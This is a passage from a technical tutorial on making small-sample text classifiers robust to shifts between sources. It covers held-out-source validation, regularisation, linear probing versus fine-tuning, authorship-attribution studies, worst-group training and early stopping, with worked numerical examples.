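Holding out a source can reveal that a cue is unreliable only if the cue's relation to the label differs between the sources in the corpus. Suppose A writes about sailing and B about chess in all five forums. A classifier that relies on the word "boat" will be right about 95% of the time on each held-out forum. The developer will see five good scores, but the classifier will fail wherever the authors change subjects.

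To make two hate-speech detectors less dependent on a few people, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per category and added hateful tweets from a second dataset. With no users shared between training and test, the detectors had F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8. On a separate collection, they scored only 51.6 and 54.1. Splitting by user had dealt with differences between users, but the separate collection also differed in how its creators had gathered and labelled the tweets.

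The benefit of the more varied training data is also unclear, because it mainly made the detectors label more tweets as hateful. On the separate collection, F1 for the hateful category rose from about 21 to 53 for one detector and from about 22 to 62 for the other, but labelling every tweet hateful would have given 59. Overall accuracy fell from 60.8% to 51.7% for the first detector and from 59.7% to 55.5% for the second.

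*HateDay* (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on a representative sample of one day's tweets and found very low performance, especially outside European languages. Political hate was common in the sample but rare in academic datasets. Detectors did better where the academic datasets covered the same targets of hate as the real tweets, but their performance was not related to the amount of data. Holding out one academic dataset at a time would have done little to reveal this problem, because political hate was rare in all of them.

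A developer can improve the test by choosing sources that differ in the way the target is expected to differ. If a classifier must work on new subjects, one forum where both authors write about both subjects is more useful than four additional forums where they do not.

### Choosing a model for a new source

Suppose a corpus comes from five forums of equal size. In four of them A mostly writes about sailing and B about chess, and in the fifth both write about both equally often. One classifier uses all words and another uses only the style cue, which is right 80% of the time everywhere. With enough training texts, the accuracies are:

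| Classifier | Random cross-validation | Each of the four forums, held out | Fifth forum, held out | Average over held-out forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 86% | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Style cue only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average over held-out forums favours the first classifier by as much as random cross-validation does, so the risk is visible only in the separate scores for each forum. A developer who compares the classifiers by their worst forum would choose the one that uses the style cue. That choice is better if the target resembles the fifth forum, but worse if it resembles the other four. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites experiments by Idrissi and colleagues in which choosing models by average validation accuracy gave significantly worse results than choosing them by accuracy on the worst group. Using the worst group requires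 knowing which group each validation text belongs to.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing a model for a source that was absent from training. The study used seven collections of images, each drawn from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one source at a time, trained networks on the others with 20 random combinations of settings, and chose one combination by each method. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden source after ordinary training on the other sources pooled together. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits.

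| Data used to choose the settings | Assumption about the target | All seven collections | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of every training source | It resembles the training sources | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Each training source in turn, held out whole | It comes from the same population of sources | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Labelled examples from the target | None | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Holding out whole sources led to the worst choices of settings, even though it imitates the real task most closely. Most of the shortfall comes from Colored MNIST, where it led to 34.2% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for a validation set drawn from all the training sources. Colored MNIST has only three sources, so with one hidden as the target and another held out for validation, each network trained on just one. Settings that worked for that network may not have suited the final one, which trained on two.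 On the other six collections, the difference between the two methods averaged less than a percentage point.

Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven in which the relation between image and label changes from source to source, as it does for "boat". *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that model versions that were highly accurate on validation data from the training sources often did poorly on the target, and attributes this to shortcuts in the validation set.

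Even choosing settings with labelled target examples added only about two points, and none of the eight special training algorithms that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. They checked each of the 20 combinations of settings on target data only once and did not use that data for early stopping, so the two-point gain may understate how much target data can help. All the collections were of images, and small text corpora may behave differently. Still, the comparison does not support choosing settings by held-out sources when there are only two or three, though the separate score for each source remains useful as a warning.

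### Estimating target accuracy from unlabelled texts

Unlabelled texts from the target are usually easy to get, and several methods try to estimate accuracy from them. The simplest averages the classifier's confidence in its answers, so an average probability of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. A refinement uses labelled validation texts to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of those texts above it equals the classifier's measured accuracy on them. The share of target texts above the same threshold is then the estimate. Another approach trains several classifiers and measures how often they agree on the target texts.

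Such methods can work when the mix of texts changes but the relation between text and label stays the same. For instance, if the target contains more borderline reviews, a well-calibrated classifier will be less confident about them, and the accuracy estimate will correctly fall.

They cannot detect that a cue has stopped predicting the label. The logistic regression that uses both the topic word and the style cue assigns its answer a probability of 0.987 when the cues agree and 0.826 when they disagree. The cues agree on half the texts in the target where the authors have changed subjects, and also in the one where a copy-editor has imposed a house style. Average confidence is therefore 91% in both, but true accuracy is 50% in the first and 95% in the second.

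### What 50 or 100 labelled target texts would settle

A small labelled sample from the target can show which cue has failed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest approach for anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for a classifier's accuracy on the target.

| Target texts labelled correctly | 50 texts | 100 texts |
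|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 80% | 67.0% to 88.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 82.6% to 94.5% |

Suppose the classifier's accuracy on new texts from the training source is known to be 95%. If it labels 25 of 50 target texts correctly, it has clearly failed, and labeling more target texts would hardly change the decision. If it gets 40 of 50 right, there is a shift gap, but it could be anywhere from 6 to 28 points. Getting 80 of 100 right narrows that range to 8 to 24 points. If it gets 45 of 50 right, there may be no gap.

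Fifty labelled target texts are also enough to choose between classifiers that differ greatly. In the target where the authors have changed subjects, the style cue would fail to outscore the topic word in about 3% of samples of 20 texts and about 0.1% of samples of 50. Twenty labelled target texts are more useful here than any number of additional source texts, which would only favour the topic word.

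A sample of 100 target texts is too small to detect small differences between classifiers reliably. If two classifiers have true target accuracies of 83% and 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of texts, the better one will score higher in only about three out of four such samples. Rare categories are also hard to assess. If a tenth of the target texts are hateful, a random sample of 100 contains about ten of them, and a classifier that finds eight of those ten has an interval for recall of 49% to 94%. Labelling additional hateful texts would narrow the interval, but precision and accuracy would then need reweighting to the true proportions.

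To avoid winner's bias, a developer with 100 target texts and several candidate classifiers can use 50 texts to choose a classifier and the other 50 to measure its performance. The two halves should not share authors or works, and the 100 texts should come from as many authors and works as possible. Testing on 50 passages from one new novel would show how well the classifier does on that novel, but very little about how well it would do on other novels.

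## Simpler models and regularisation

Developers who have no labelled texts from the target domain often choose a simpler model, hoping it will rely less on the peculiarities of the training sample. Whether it does depends on what makes the model simple.

### Four meanings of "simple"

A model can be simple because it has few adjustable parameters, few features, small weights, or features that someone has restricted using knowledge of the task. These properties don't always go together. A logistic regression on 20,000 word counts has a simple form, but if it is trained on 200 documents, it has 100 weights for each document. A linear classifier on a frozen BERT model has fewer than 800 adjustable weights, but it uses features computed with 110 million fixed weights.

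| Meaning of "simple" | Example | Generalisation gap | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | Training only the last layer of a network | Usually smaller | No dependable effect |
| Fewer features | Keeping 100 words out of 20,000 | Usually smaller | Smaller only if the discarded words include the shortcut |
| Smaller weights | An L2 penalty | Usually smaller | No dependable effect |
| Features restricted by knowledge of the task | Using only punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" | Usually smaller | Smaller if the knowledge is right about the target |

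In the sailing-and-chess example, a developer could keep the 100 words that best predict the author in the training texts, or the 100 most common words in English. Both classifiers would have 100 features, but the first would almost certainly include "boat", which is not on the list of common words. The second list is safer, assuming that each writer uses common words in much the same way whatever the subject.

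### L2 and L1 penalties

An L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights to the loss, so that training minimises

average loss + (α/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²)

The developer chooses the strength α, usually by cross-validation, and normally leaves the intercept out of the sum. An L1 penalty uses absolute values instead:

average loss + α × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

The L2 penalty shrinks every weight but rarely makes one exactly zero, whereas the L1 penalty sets many weights to zero and so also selects features.

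Both penalties work well against chance patterns. Suppose a word occurs in five of 200 documents, all in the same category by chance. Without a penalty, a larger weight on this word always lowers the loss, so training can increase the weight without limit. With an L2 penalty, training stops increasing the weight when a further increase would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the loss. Per unit of weight, an increase lowers the loss by at most 5/200 and raises the penalty by α times the current weight. At α = 0.1, the weight therefore cannot exceed 0.25, and it would be about 0.12 if the classifier had no other features. For a word found in only one document, the limit is 0.05.

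A shortcut is different because it improves predictions on a large share of the training texts. In the topic-word example, let each cue be +1 when it points to author A and −1 when it points to B. With enough training texts to ignore sampling noise, an L2 penalty gives these results:

| Strength α | Weight of the topic word | Weight of the style cue | Source error | Target error | Average loss in the target |
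|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 5% | 50% | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 2.35 | 0.98 | 5% | 50% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.58 | 5% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 5% | 50% | 0.65 |

The topic word keeps the larger weight at every penalty strength, so it decides the answer whenever the two cues disagree. The penalty makes the classifier less confident, which nearly halves its average loss in the target. This helps anyone who relies on the probabilities, but the classifier still gives the same answers and is wrong half the time.

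An L1 penalty does more harm in this example. At any strength from about 0.12 up to 0.45, it removes the style cue and keeps the topic word. Both penalties grow with the size of a weight, so they favour the cue that lowers the source loss most. Neither the penalty nor the source loss depends on whether a cue will still predict the label in new texts.

Penalising only the topic word would reduce the target error to 20% once the penalty strength exceeds about 0.14, because the style cue then has the larger weight. The source error would rise to 20%, so a developer who tuned the strength by cross-validation would reject this setting. To use it anyway, the developer would need to know in advance that "boat" is a topic word and that the authors may change subjects.

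### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each input value or internal network value to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. This makes it harder for a network to rely on a combination of values that happened to fit a few training texts. The finished classifier uses all the values.

For a linear model trained with squared error, the average effect is the same as adding a penalty to the loss on each text:

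p/(1 − p) × (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + … + wₘ²xₘ²)

where x₁ to xₘ are the text's features. Dropout is therefore closely related to an L2 penalty.

Hiding the topic word in half the training steps makes the classifier learn the style cue, but it had already learned that cue without the hiding. Because the two cues err independently, the best weight for each is the same whether or not the other is visible. With p = 0.5, the only change comes from doubling the visible values, which halves the weights to 1.47 for the topic word and 0.69 for style, so the classifier still follows the topic word whenever the two cues disagree.

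### Limiting changes to a pretrained model

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step and, in its basic form, has the same effect as an L2 penalty. In a pretrained model, zero is an odd value to shrink towards, because the weights hold what the model learned in pretraining. A developer can instead penalise the distance from the pretrained weights:

average loss + (α/2) × [ (w₁ − p₁)² + (w₂ − p₂)² + … ]

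where p₁, p₂ and so on are the pretrained values. A weight then moves far only if many training texts support the change. The new classification layer has no pretrained values, so it needs an ordinary penalty.

Freezing a layer means not updating it, which amounts to an infinitely strong penalty of this kind. Developers often freeze the early layers of a network and train the later ones. In linear probing, they freeze the whole pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on its output. Even the 768 weights of a probe on BERT can fit any labelling of 200 documents, so a linear probe needs a penalty too.

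Low-rank adapters leave the pretrained weights in place and add a small trainable correction to some of them. If W is a pretrained table of weights with 768 rows and 768 columns, the adapted version is

W + B × A

where B has 768 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 768 columns. With r = 8, the correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. Adapting two such tables in each of BERT's 12 layers gives about 295,000 adjustable numbers, or 0.3% of the model. On 200 texts, that is still nearly 1,500 per text. An adapter saves a great deal of memory, but its parameter count alone does not prevent overfitting.

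These methods limit how much a small sample can change the model, but they don't control which pretrained features the new classifier uses. Because embeddings reflect content, a linear classifier on frozen embeddings could easily separate texts about sailing from texts about chess.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Frozen features can still transfer better than fine-tuned ones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two on images in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They measured accuracy on new images from six training sources and on ten test collections that differed from them, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

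| Method | Average accuracy, training sources | Average accuracy, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A developer choosing between full fine-tuning and linear probing by validation score would usually have picked full fine-tuning, which did better on five of the six training sources. But linear probing did better on eight of the ten other collections. The two exceptions had been designed to resemble the training source closely.

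A small example based on theirs shows how the damage occurs. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained model supplies the feature x₁ + x₂. The new last layer multiplies this feature by a weight v, which starts at zero. x₂ is zero in every training example.

Linear probing changes only the last-layer weight v and stops at v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning changes both v and the feature. With small training steps, it stops when v is about 1.25 and the feature has become 1.60x₁ + x₂. Their product is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training examples perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. The coefficient of x₂ inside the feature never changed, because x₂ is zero in every training example, while v adapted to the changed coefficient of x₁.

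Stopping training sooner would not fix this, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. They also tested it by using the target images themselves to choose the stopping point and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3% on the other sources, against 67.1% for linear probing.

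The two-stage method avoids the problem by starting fine-tuning from the linear probe's weights. In the example, v already equals 2, so the training error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. In one of the real collections, the two-stage method changed the network's internal features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning. It takes little extra time, since the linear layer trains quickly.

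The theory depends on the pretrained features being good. When Kumar and colleagues used an older pretrained network with poorer features, fine-tuning could do better than linear probing even on different sources. Their proof also assumes that one rule gives the correct output in both the training source and the target. This assumption holds when only the mix of texts changes, but not when "boat" stops predicting the author. Freezing the features can preserve knowledge that the training sample doesn't cover, but we still can't tell from them which cue will fail.

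Their training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million, so small samples did not cause the difference. In *How to Fine-tune Models with Few Samples*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the best method for very small samples depends on the number of examples. They trained image classifiers on five categories with 1, 5 or 20 examples each and averaged the results over 600 random draws. With one example per category, linear probing was better on most datasets, but full fine-tuning overtook it as the number of examples grew.

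The test images in that study came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a shift between the two. Someone building a text classifier with 100 documents per category might therefore find that full fine-tuning has the better development score but the worse target score. Because both studies used images, their results are a reason to include a linear probe and the two-stage method in a comparison, but they can't be used to predict which method will perform best on text.

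Using a simpler classifier is compatible with pretraining. Kumar and colleagues report that both linear probing and full fine-tuning improved on training a network from scratch. A linear probe trains only a simple classifier on the labelled sample, and its advantage comes from the large pretrained model underneath.

### N-grams and BERT at different sample sizes

For authorship attribution, a linear model on character n-grams is often hard to beat. *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton, 2022) tested several methods on common datasets with standardised splits. Its n-gram method combines logistic regressions on character n-grams, sequences of parts of speech and summary statistics. The table compares this method with a fine-tuned BERT, using accuracy calculated for each author and then averaged. The word counts are each dataset's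 total words divided by its number of authors.

| Dataset | Words per author | N-grams | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN20 (various texts) | 6,000 | 43.5% | 23.8% |
| CMCC (various texts) | 22,000 | 86.5% | 60.3% |
| Guardian (opinion articles) | 36,000 | 100% | 84.2% |
| CCAT50 (news) | 50,000 | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| Blogs50 (blog posts) | 162,000 | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| IMDb62 (film reviews) | 348,000 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
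| Gutenberg (books) | 422,000 | 57.7% | 59.1% |

N-grams outperformed BERT by 11 to 26 points on the four datasets with up to 50,000 words per author. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within three points of each other. Tyo and colleagues suggest n-grams for fewer than 50,000 words per author and BERT for more than 100,000. A corpus of 200 documents of 500 words each, by ten authors, has only 10,000 words per author.

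The datasets also differ in genre, text length and number of authors, so sample size may not explain the whole pattern. Training both methods on increasing amounts of text from the same authors would be a cleaner test. The n-gram method also outperformed BERT when the test texts had new topics or genres, but those datasets were all small, and Tyo and colleagues expect BERT to outperform it on larger ones.

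The result supports only one kind of simplicity. An n-gram model is simple because it adds up weighted counts, most of which are obviously connected with spelling, punctuation or word endings. It can still have hundreds of thousands of features, far more than the 768 numbers in BERT's output.

The ranking was different for verification, which Tyo and colleagues measured by AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of texts by the same author scores higher than a randomly chosen pair by different authors. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

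| Verification dataset | N-grams | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| PAN21 (various texts) | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.774 | 0.894 |
| Blogs | 0.541 | 0.920 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 0.874 | 0.962 |

Tyo and colleagues attribute BERT's advantage to verification having only two categories, "same author" and "different authors", which gives each a very large amount of training text. The two methods tied on PAN21, the only one of the four datasets whose test authors are all absent from training. BERT may also have benefited from having seen the test authors before in the other three, which were split randomly, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

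There is evidence that broad prior training can help neural models transfer to new topics and genres. Tyo and colleagues applied two neural verification models to attribution on the two smallest datasets, CMCC and Guardian. Training the models first on the large PAN20 verification dataset raised their accuracy on new topics and genres in all eight comparisons, by between 1 and 21 points. However, even the best result was more than 25 points below the n-gram method.

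### A verifier based on grammar

Knowledge of the task can restrict a model more than a general penalty does. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, built a verifier called LambdaG on the theory that people have individual habits in how they combine function words, such as "the", "of" and "if", with other parts of a sentence. To decide whether a known author wrote a disputed text, it works as follows:

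1. Replace words that carry content with grammatical labels such as NOUN or VERB, and keep function words and punctuation.
2. Use the known author's texts to build a model that gives the probability of each word, label or punctuation mark from up to nine that precede it in the sentence.
3. Build 100 similar models from random samples of sentences by other people, each with as many sentences as the known author's sample.
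4. For every item in the disputed text, average the logarithm of this ratio over the 100 comparison models:

   probability under the author's model / probability under the comparison model

5. Add up the averages, and use labelled cases to convert the total into a probability that the known author wrote the text.

The last step is a logistic regression with one feature, so the labelled cases determine only a weight and an intercept, and very few cases can be enough. Everything else comes from the known author's texts, a collection of other people's texts and assumptions about grammar.

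Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on 12 English corpora, testing on authors absent from the training cases. LambdaG had the highest accuracy on seven corpora and the second highest on four. Replacing the content words raised its accuracy on all 12, by 0.5 to 8 points. The table shows five of the corpora, including those where other methods did clearly better. LUAR is a pretrained neural network for authorship, which they fine-tuned on the original texts. The logistic regression uses the differences between two texts across thousands of features, computed after the same replacement of content words.

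| Corpus | Training cases | LambdaG | LUAR | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 64 | 90.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Travel reviews | 120 | 76.0% | 70.6% | 53.3% |
| Question-and-answer posts on different topics | 150 | 87.3% | 61.4% | 93.9% |
| Film reviews | 400 | 79.6% | 82.7% | 61.8% |
| News articles | 1,776 | 70.5% | 81.2% | 66.3% |

The logistic regression was the best method on one corpus and little better than guessing on another, so using a linear model does not guarantee good performance. LambdaG was more consistent, which supports using theory to restrict the features. Its consistency does not prove that the theory of grammar is correct, because LambdaG also differs from the other methods in how it compares an author with other people.

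LUAR's advantage on news articles may come partly from content words. When Nini and colleagues fine-tuned it on texts without content words, its accuracy on news articles fell from 81.2% to 58.3%. Part of that fall could have occurred because LUAR was pretrained on ordinary text and the altered texts were unfamiliar. If the advantage did come from content words, it would last only as long as the journalists kept writing about the same subjects.

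The restriction still leaves some cues that might fail, because grammar also changes with genre. LambdaG lost accuracy when the comparison texts and the disputed texts came from very different genres.

### How much a restriction can cost

Removing features also removes useful information. Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, measured this loss on 392 Romanian source texts by ten authors. They kept all parts of each work on the same side of the split and held out 58 works for a single final test.

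The most restricted classifier uses only how often each character occurs, plus a few summary figures such as the share of punctuation. A second classifier uses the positions of spaces, punctuation, digits and Romanian diacritics, for example how regularly commas recur. CHiPS-F combines the two. The comparison model is a linear support vector machine trained on all sequences of two to five characters.

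| Classifier | Number of features | Correct out of 58 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-character frequencies | 102 | 53 (91%) | 81% to 96% |
| Positions of selected characters | 144 | 49 (84%) | 73% to 92% |
| CHiPS-F, combining both | 246 | 54 (93%) | 84% to 97% |
| Sequences of two to five characters | 451,365 | 58 (100%) | 94% to 100% |

An unrestricted classifier with nearly 2,000 times as many features as CHiPS-F made no mistakes, so a large feature count did not cause visible overfitting here. However, the two classifiers differed on only four works. If they were equally good, the chance that the unrestricted one would be right in all four disagreements is about 6%.

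Avram and Ţurcaş checked whether the perfect score had a trivial explanation. They found the work's own title in 27 of the 63 test files, and one pair of nearly identical texts by the same author on opposite sides of the split. The classifier still got all 58 works right after they masked names and titles and removed the first and last lines of each file. This makes leakage from titles unlikely, but an author's period, favourite genre and publisher could still have helped the classifier.

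The test therefore measures the performance lost through the restriction but not its benefit, because all the test works came from the same collection as the training works, and the split did not separate topics, genres or periods. Avram and Ţurcaş leave cross-genre testing to future work. If the longer sequences depended on subject matter, the restricted classifier might do better than the unrestricted one on new subjects, but it might also do worse by as much as it did in this test, or more.

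Single characters can be shortcuts too. Avram and Ţurcaş's single-character classifier got 51 works right without punctuation and 47 with letters alone. Some of the information in the removed characters may reflect the author's habits, and some may reflect an editor's. If a copy-editor imposes a house style, as in the earlier example, a classifier restricted to punctuation would do worse than one that uses topic words.

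None of these three authorship studies tested a prompted large language model. Prompting involves no labelled sample to memorise, but choosing the best of many prompts on a small validation set still produces winner's bias. Avram and Ţurcaş note that such models may have been exposed to the test data in training. For well-known literary works, a model might recognise the text instead of the style.

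### Regularisation and training for the worst group

A penalty can help reduce the shift gap when it is combined with information about which texts belong together. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all texts. Worst-group training minimises the highest average loss in any group:

minimise the largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …)

In the earlier five-forum example, the topic word predicts the author in four forums but not the fifth. Ordinary training on all five gives the topic word a weight of 1.82 and the style cue 1.39, so the topic word decides the answer. Any weight on the topic word raises the loss in the fifth forum. With enough texts, worst-group training therefore gives the topic word a weight of zero and relies on the style cue, which is right 80% of the time in every forum.

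With only 200 documents and 20,000 words, the method can fail completely. A classifier that memorises every document has almost no loss in any forum, including the fifth. The largest loss is as close to zero as the average, so there is no longer any reason to prefer the style cue.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that large neural networks could fit all the training data, so poor results in some groups appeared only on new data. Worst-group training became useful when the researchers added an unusually strong L2 penalty or stopped training early. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one natural language inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

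The penalty prevents the classifier from memorising the few texts in which the shortcut fails, so those texts still produce a loss. Worst-group training then gives that loss more weight than averaging would. With a penalty alone, the classifier still relies on the topic word, as the L2 example showed.

Worst-group training needs group labels and at least one group in which the shortcut fails. If the authors kept to their own subjects in all five forums, the classifier would still rely on the topic word. The developer also has to choose the penalty strength by worst-group performance, because choosing it by average accuracy would favour the topic word again. In a small corpus, the worst group may contain only a handful of validation texts, so the choice can depend mostly on chance.

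## Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training, or keeping an earlier version of the model, when a validation score stops improving. It is popular for neural networks because it leaves the loss function unchanged and takes little extra computation. With a few hundred texts from one source, however, it can end training at an almost random point, or before the classifier has learned what it needs to classify texts from other sources.

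### The procedure

An epoch is one pass through the training texts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights. The developer chooses an evaluation interval, a score to watch, a maximum length of training and a patience, which is the number of evaluations without improvement to allow. The program then works as follows:

1. Train for one evaluation interval, for example one epoch.
2. Score the model on the validation set.
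3. If the score is the best so far, save a checkpoint and set the count of failed evaluations to zero. Otherwise, add one to the count.
4. Stop if the count has reached the patience or training has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, return to step 1.
5. Load the saved checkpoint and use it as the final model.

Suppose the patience is three and validation accuracy after successive epochs is 80%, 84%, 88%, 86%, 88% and 86%. Training stops after the sixth epoch, and the program keeps the checkpoint from the third because the fifth only tied with it. A developer who forgets step 5 gets the model from the sixth epoch.

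When fine-tuning, developers usually raise the learning rate during the first tenth of training and then lower it steadily to zero, so they have to fix the total number of steps in advance. Stopping early skips the small updates at the end of this schedule. Many developers therefore run the whole schedule and use the validation score only to pick a checkpoint.

### Why it works like an L2 penalty

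The link with the L2 penalty is easiest to see in least squares, where the loss is half the average squared error. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes small steps, and t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The features can be recombined into directions that are uncorrelated in the training texts. Each direction has an eigenvalue s, the average squared value of the training texts along it. If w* is the weight that fits the training texts best along one direction, gradient descent changes the current weight w at the rate

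s × (w* − w)

Starting from zero, this gives

w = w* × (1 − exp(−ts))

An L2 penalty of strength λ gives w* × s/(s + λ) instead. With λ = 1/t, the two fractions are close:

| ts | Fraction of w* reached by time t | Fraction of w* under an L2 penalty with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 71% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 91% |
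| 100 | 100% | 99% |

They differ most, by about 20 percentage points, when ts is near 2.5. In both cases, directions with large eigenvalues get almost their full weight and those with small eigenvalues get almost none.

In a corpus of 200 documents, a cue that is +1 in some documents and −1 in the rest has an eigenvalue of 1. A word that occurs once in each of five documents has an eigenvalue of 5/200, or 0.025. If neither is correlated with any other feature, the cue has 99% of its full weight at t = 5, while the rare word has 12%. By t = 200, the rare word has also reached 99%. Stopping between these two times protects the classifier from chance patterns in rare words, but it also discards any useful information they carry.

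For logistic regression and neural networks, the match is only approximate. Fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained weights instead of zero, so stopping early resembles a penalty on the distance from those weights.

### Loss or accuracy as the watched score

Validation loss and validation accuracy can stop improving at different times. Suppose a classifier labels 85 of 100 validation texts correctly, giving the correct label a probability of 0.8 on those texts and 0.3 on the other 15. Its average loss is 0.37. Later in training, it labels 88 texts correctly, giving the correct label a probability of 0.98 on those texts but only 0.01 on the other 12. Accuracy has risen by three points, but the average loss has also risen, to 0.57, and nearly all of that loss comes from the 12 confident mistakes.

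*StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish BERT classifier that detects stigma about stuttering. Its validation loss began to rise after the early epochs, but its macroaveraged F1 did not show a matching decline. The developers therefore trained it for at most 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation F1.

A similar pattern occurs in pretraining. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters that made 64 training passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its validation loss began to rise, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving. Accuracy could improve even though the loss rose on both the correct and the incorrect answers, because the model's choice depends only on which answer has the lower loss.

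Validation loss is still informative. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), seven modified training methods all had lower validation loss and higher average accuracy on other tasks than the baseline. The rankings by loss and by accuracy did not match exactly, but the accuracy scores of such small models are noisy.

The choice of score should depend on how people will use the classifier. If they will rely on its probabilities, loss is better because it penalises misplaced confidence. If they need only labels, accuracy or F1 is more relevant, although accuracy on 50 texts changes in steps of two percentage points, so checkpoints often tie. A developer can also choose the checkpoint by accuracy and correct its confidence afterwards. In the example above, dividing the sigmoid function's input by 2.2 lowers the loss from 0.57 to 0.40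 without changing any label.

### What goes wrong with few validation texts

With a small validation set, the stopping point depends heavily on noise. Suppose true accuracy rises by two percentage points between two evaluations, and on 10% of texts one checkpoint is right and the other is wrong. On 50 validation texts, the better checkpoint fails to score higher about 41% of the time. If training stops after one evaluation without improvement (a patience of one), it would then end while the classifier was still improving. A longer patience makes this less likely, but creates more chances to save a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

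Early stopping requires held-out texts, which cannot be used for training. A developer with 200 documents can train on 150, use the other 50 to find the stopping point, and then retrain on all 200, but has no validation texts left to check the result. It is also unclear whether to retrain for the same number of epochs or the same number of steps, since the same number of epochs now takes a third more steps.

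The saved checkpoint's score on the texts used to choose it is too high on average because of winner's bias. The bias is smaller than when choosing among unrelated models, because neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes. The reported accuracy still has to come from texts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. In cross-validation, the texts used to decide when to stop must therefore come from the training part of each fold.

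### Stopping without a validation set

The simplest alternative is to train for a fixed number of steps, chosen from earlier work or from experience with similar data. This leaves every text available for training and creates no winner's bias on the developer's own corpus, but the number may not suit that corpus.

A developer can use cross-validation to choose the number of training epochs. With five folds, the developer trains five models for the maximum number of epochs, averages their validation scores at each epoch, and trains a final model on all 200 documents for the number of epochs with the best average. This takes six training runs, but every document contributes to the choice. The best average still slightly overstates accuracy because it was selected as the best, so an unbiased estimate requires nested cross-validation.

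Kohút and Hradiš (2025), in *Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts*, note that only one earlier group in their field had used cross-validation to decide when to stop training, while others had used held-out sets or fixed numbers of epochs. In their experiments on 27 writers, adapting a handwriting recogniser worked reliably from 16 lines of text, which cut its character error rate by about 10%, and 256 lines cut it by 40%. However, a transcribed line gives the model many characters to learn from, whereas a labelled document gives a classifier only one label.

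Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, propose a rule that needs no held-out texts at all. It asks whether the remaining gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights, is larger than chance alone would produce. For n training texts and m weights, training stops when

1 − (n/m) × (g₁²/v₁ + g₂²/v₂ + … + gₘ²/vₘ) > 0

where g is the average gradient for a weight and v is the variance of that gradient across the training texts. If further training had nothing real left to learn about a weight, n × g²/v would average 1. Training therefore continues as long as the average over all weights is above 1. With 200 texts and v = 0.04, for example, a gradient of 0.02 gives a value of 2 and favours continuing, while a gradient of 0.01 gives 0.5 and favours stopping.

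Computing the variances adds about 25% to the computation needed for each gradient. Mahsereci and colleagues tested the rule on regression problems, logistic regression and small neural networks, and consider it viable. In a logistic regression on breast cancer data, the gradient rule gave a stopping point, but validation loss did not because it fell throughout training.

Word counts pose a problem for this rule because a word that occurs in only one training text has an n × g²/v of exactly 1, however long training has lasted. Such words often make up much of a small corpus's vocabulary, and their values don't help decide when to stop. The rule also measures only the sampling noise of the training source, so it cannot detect a shortcut.

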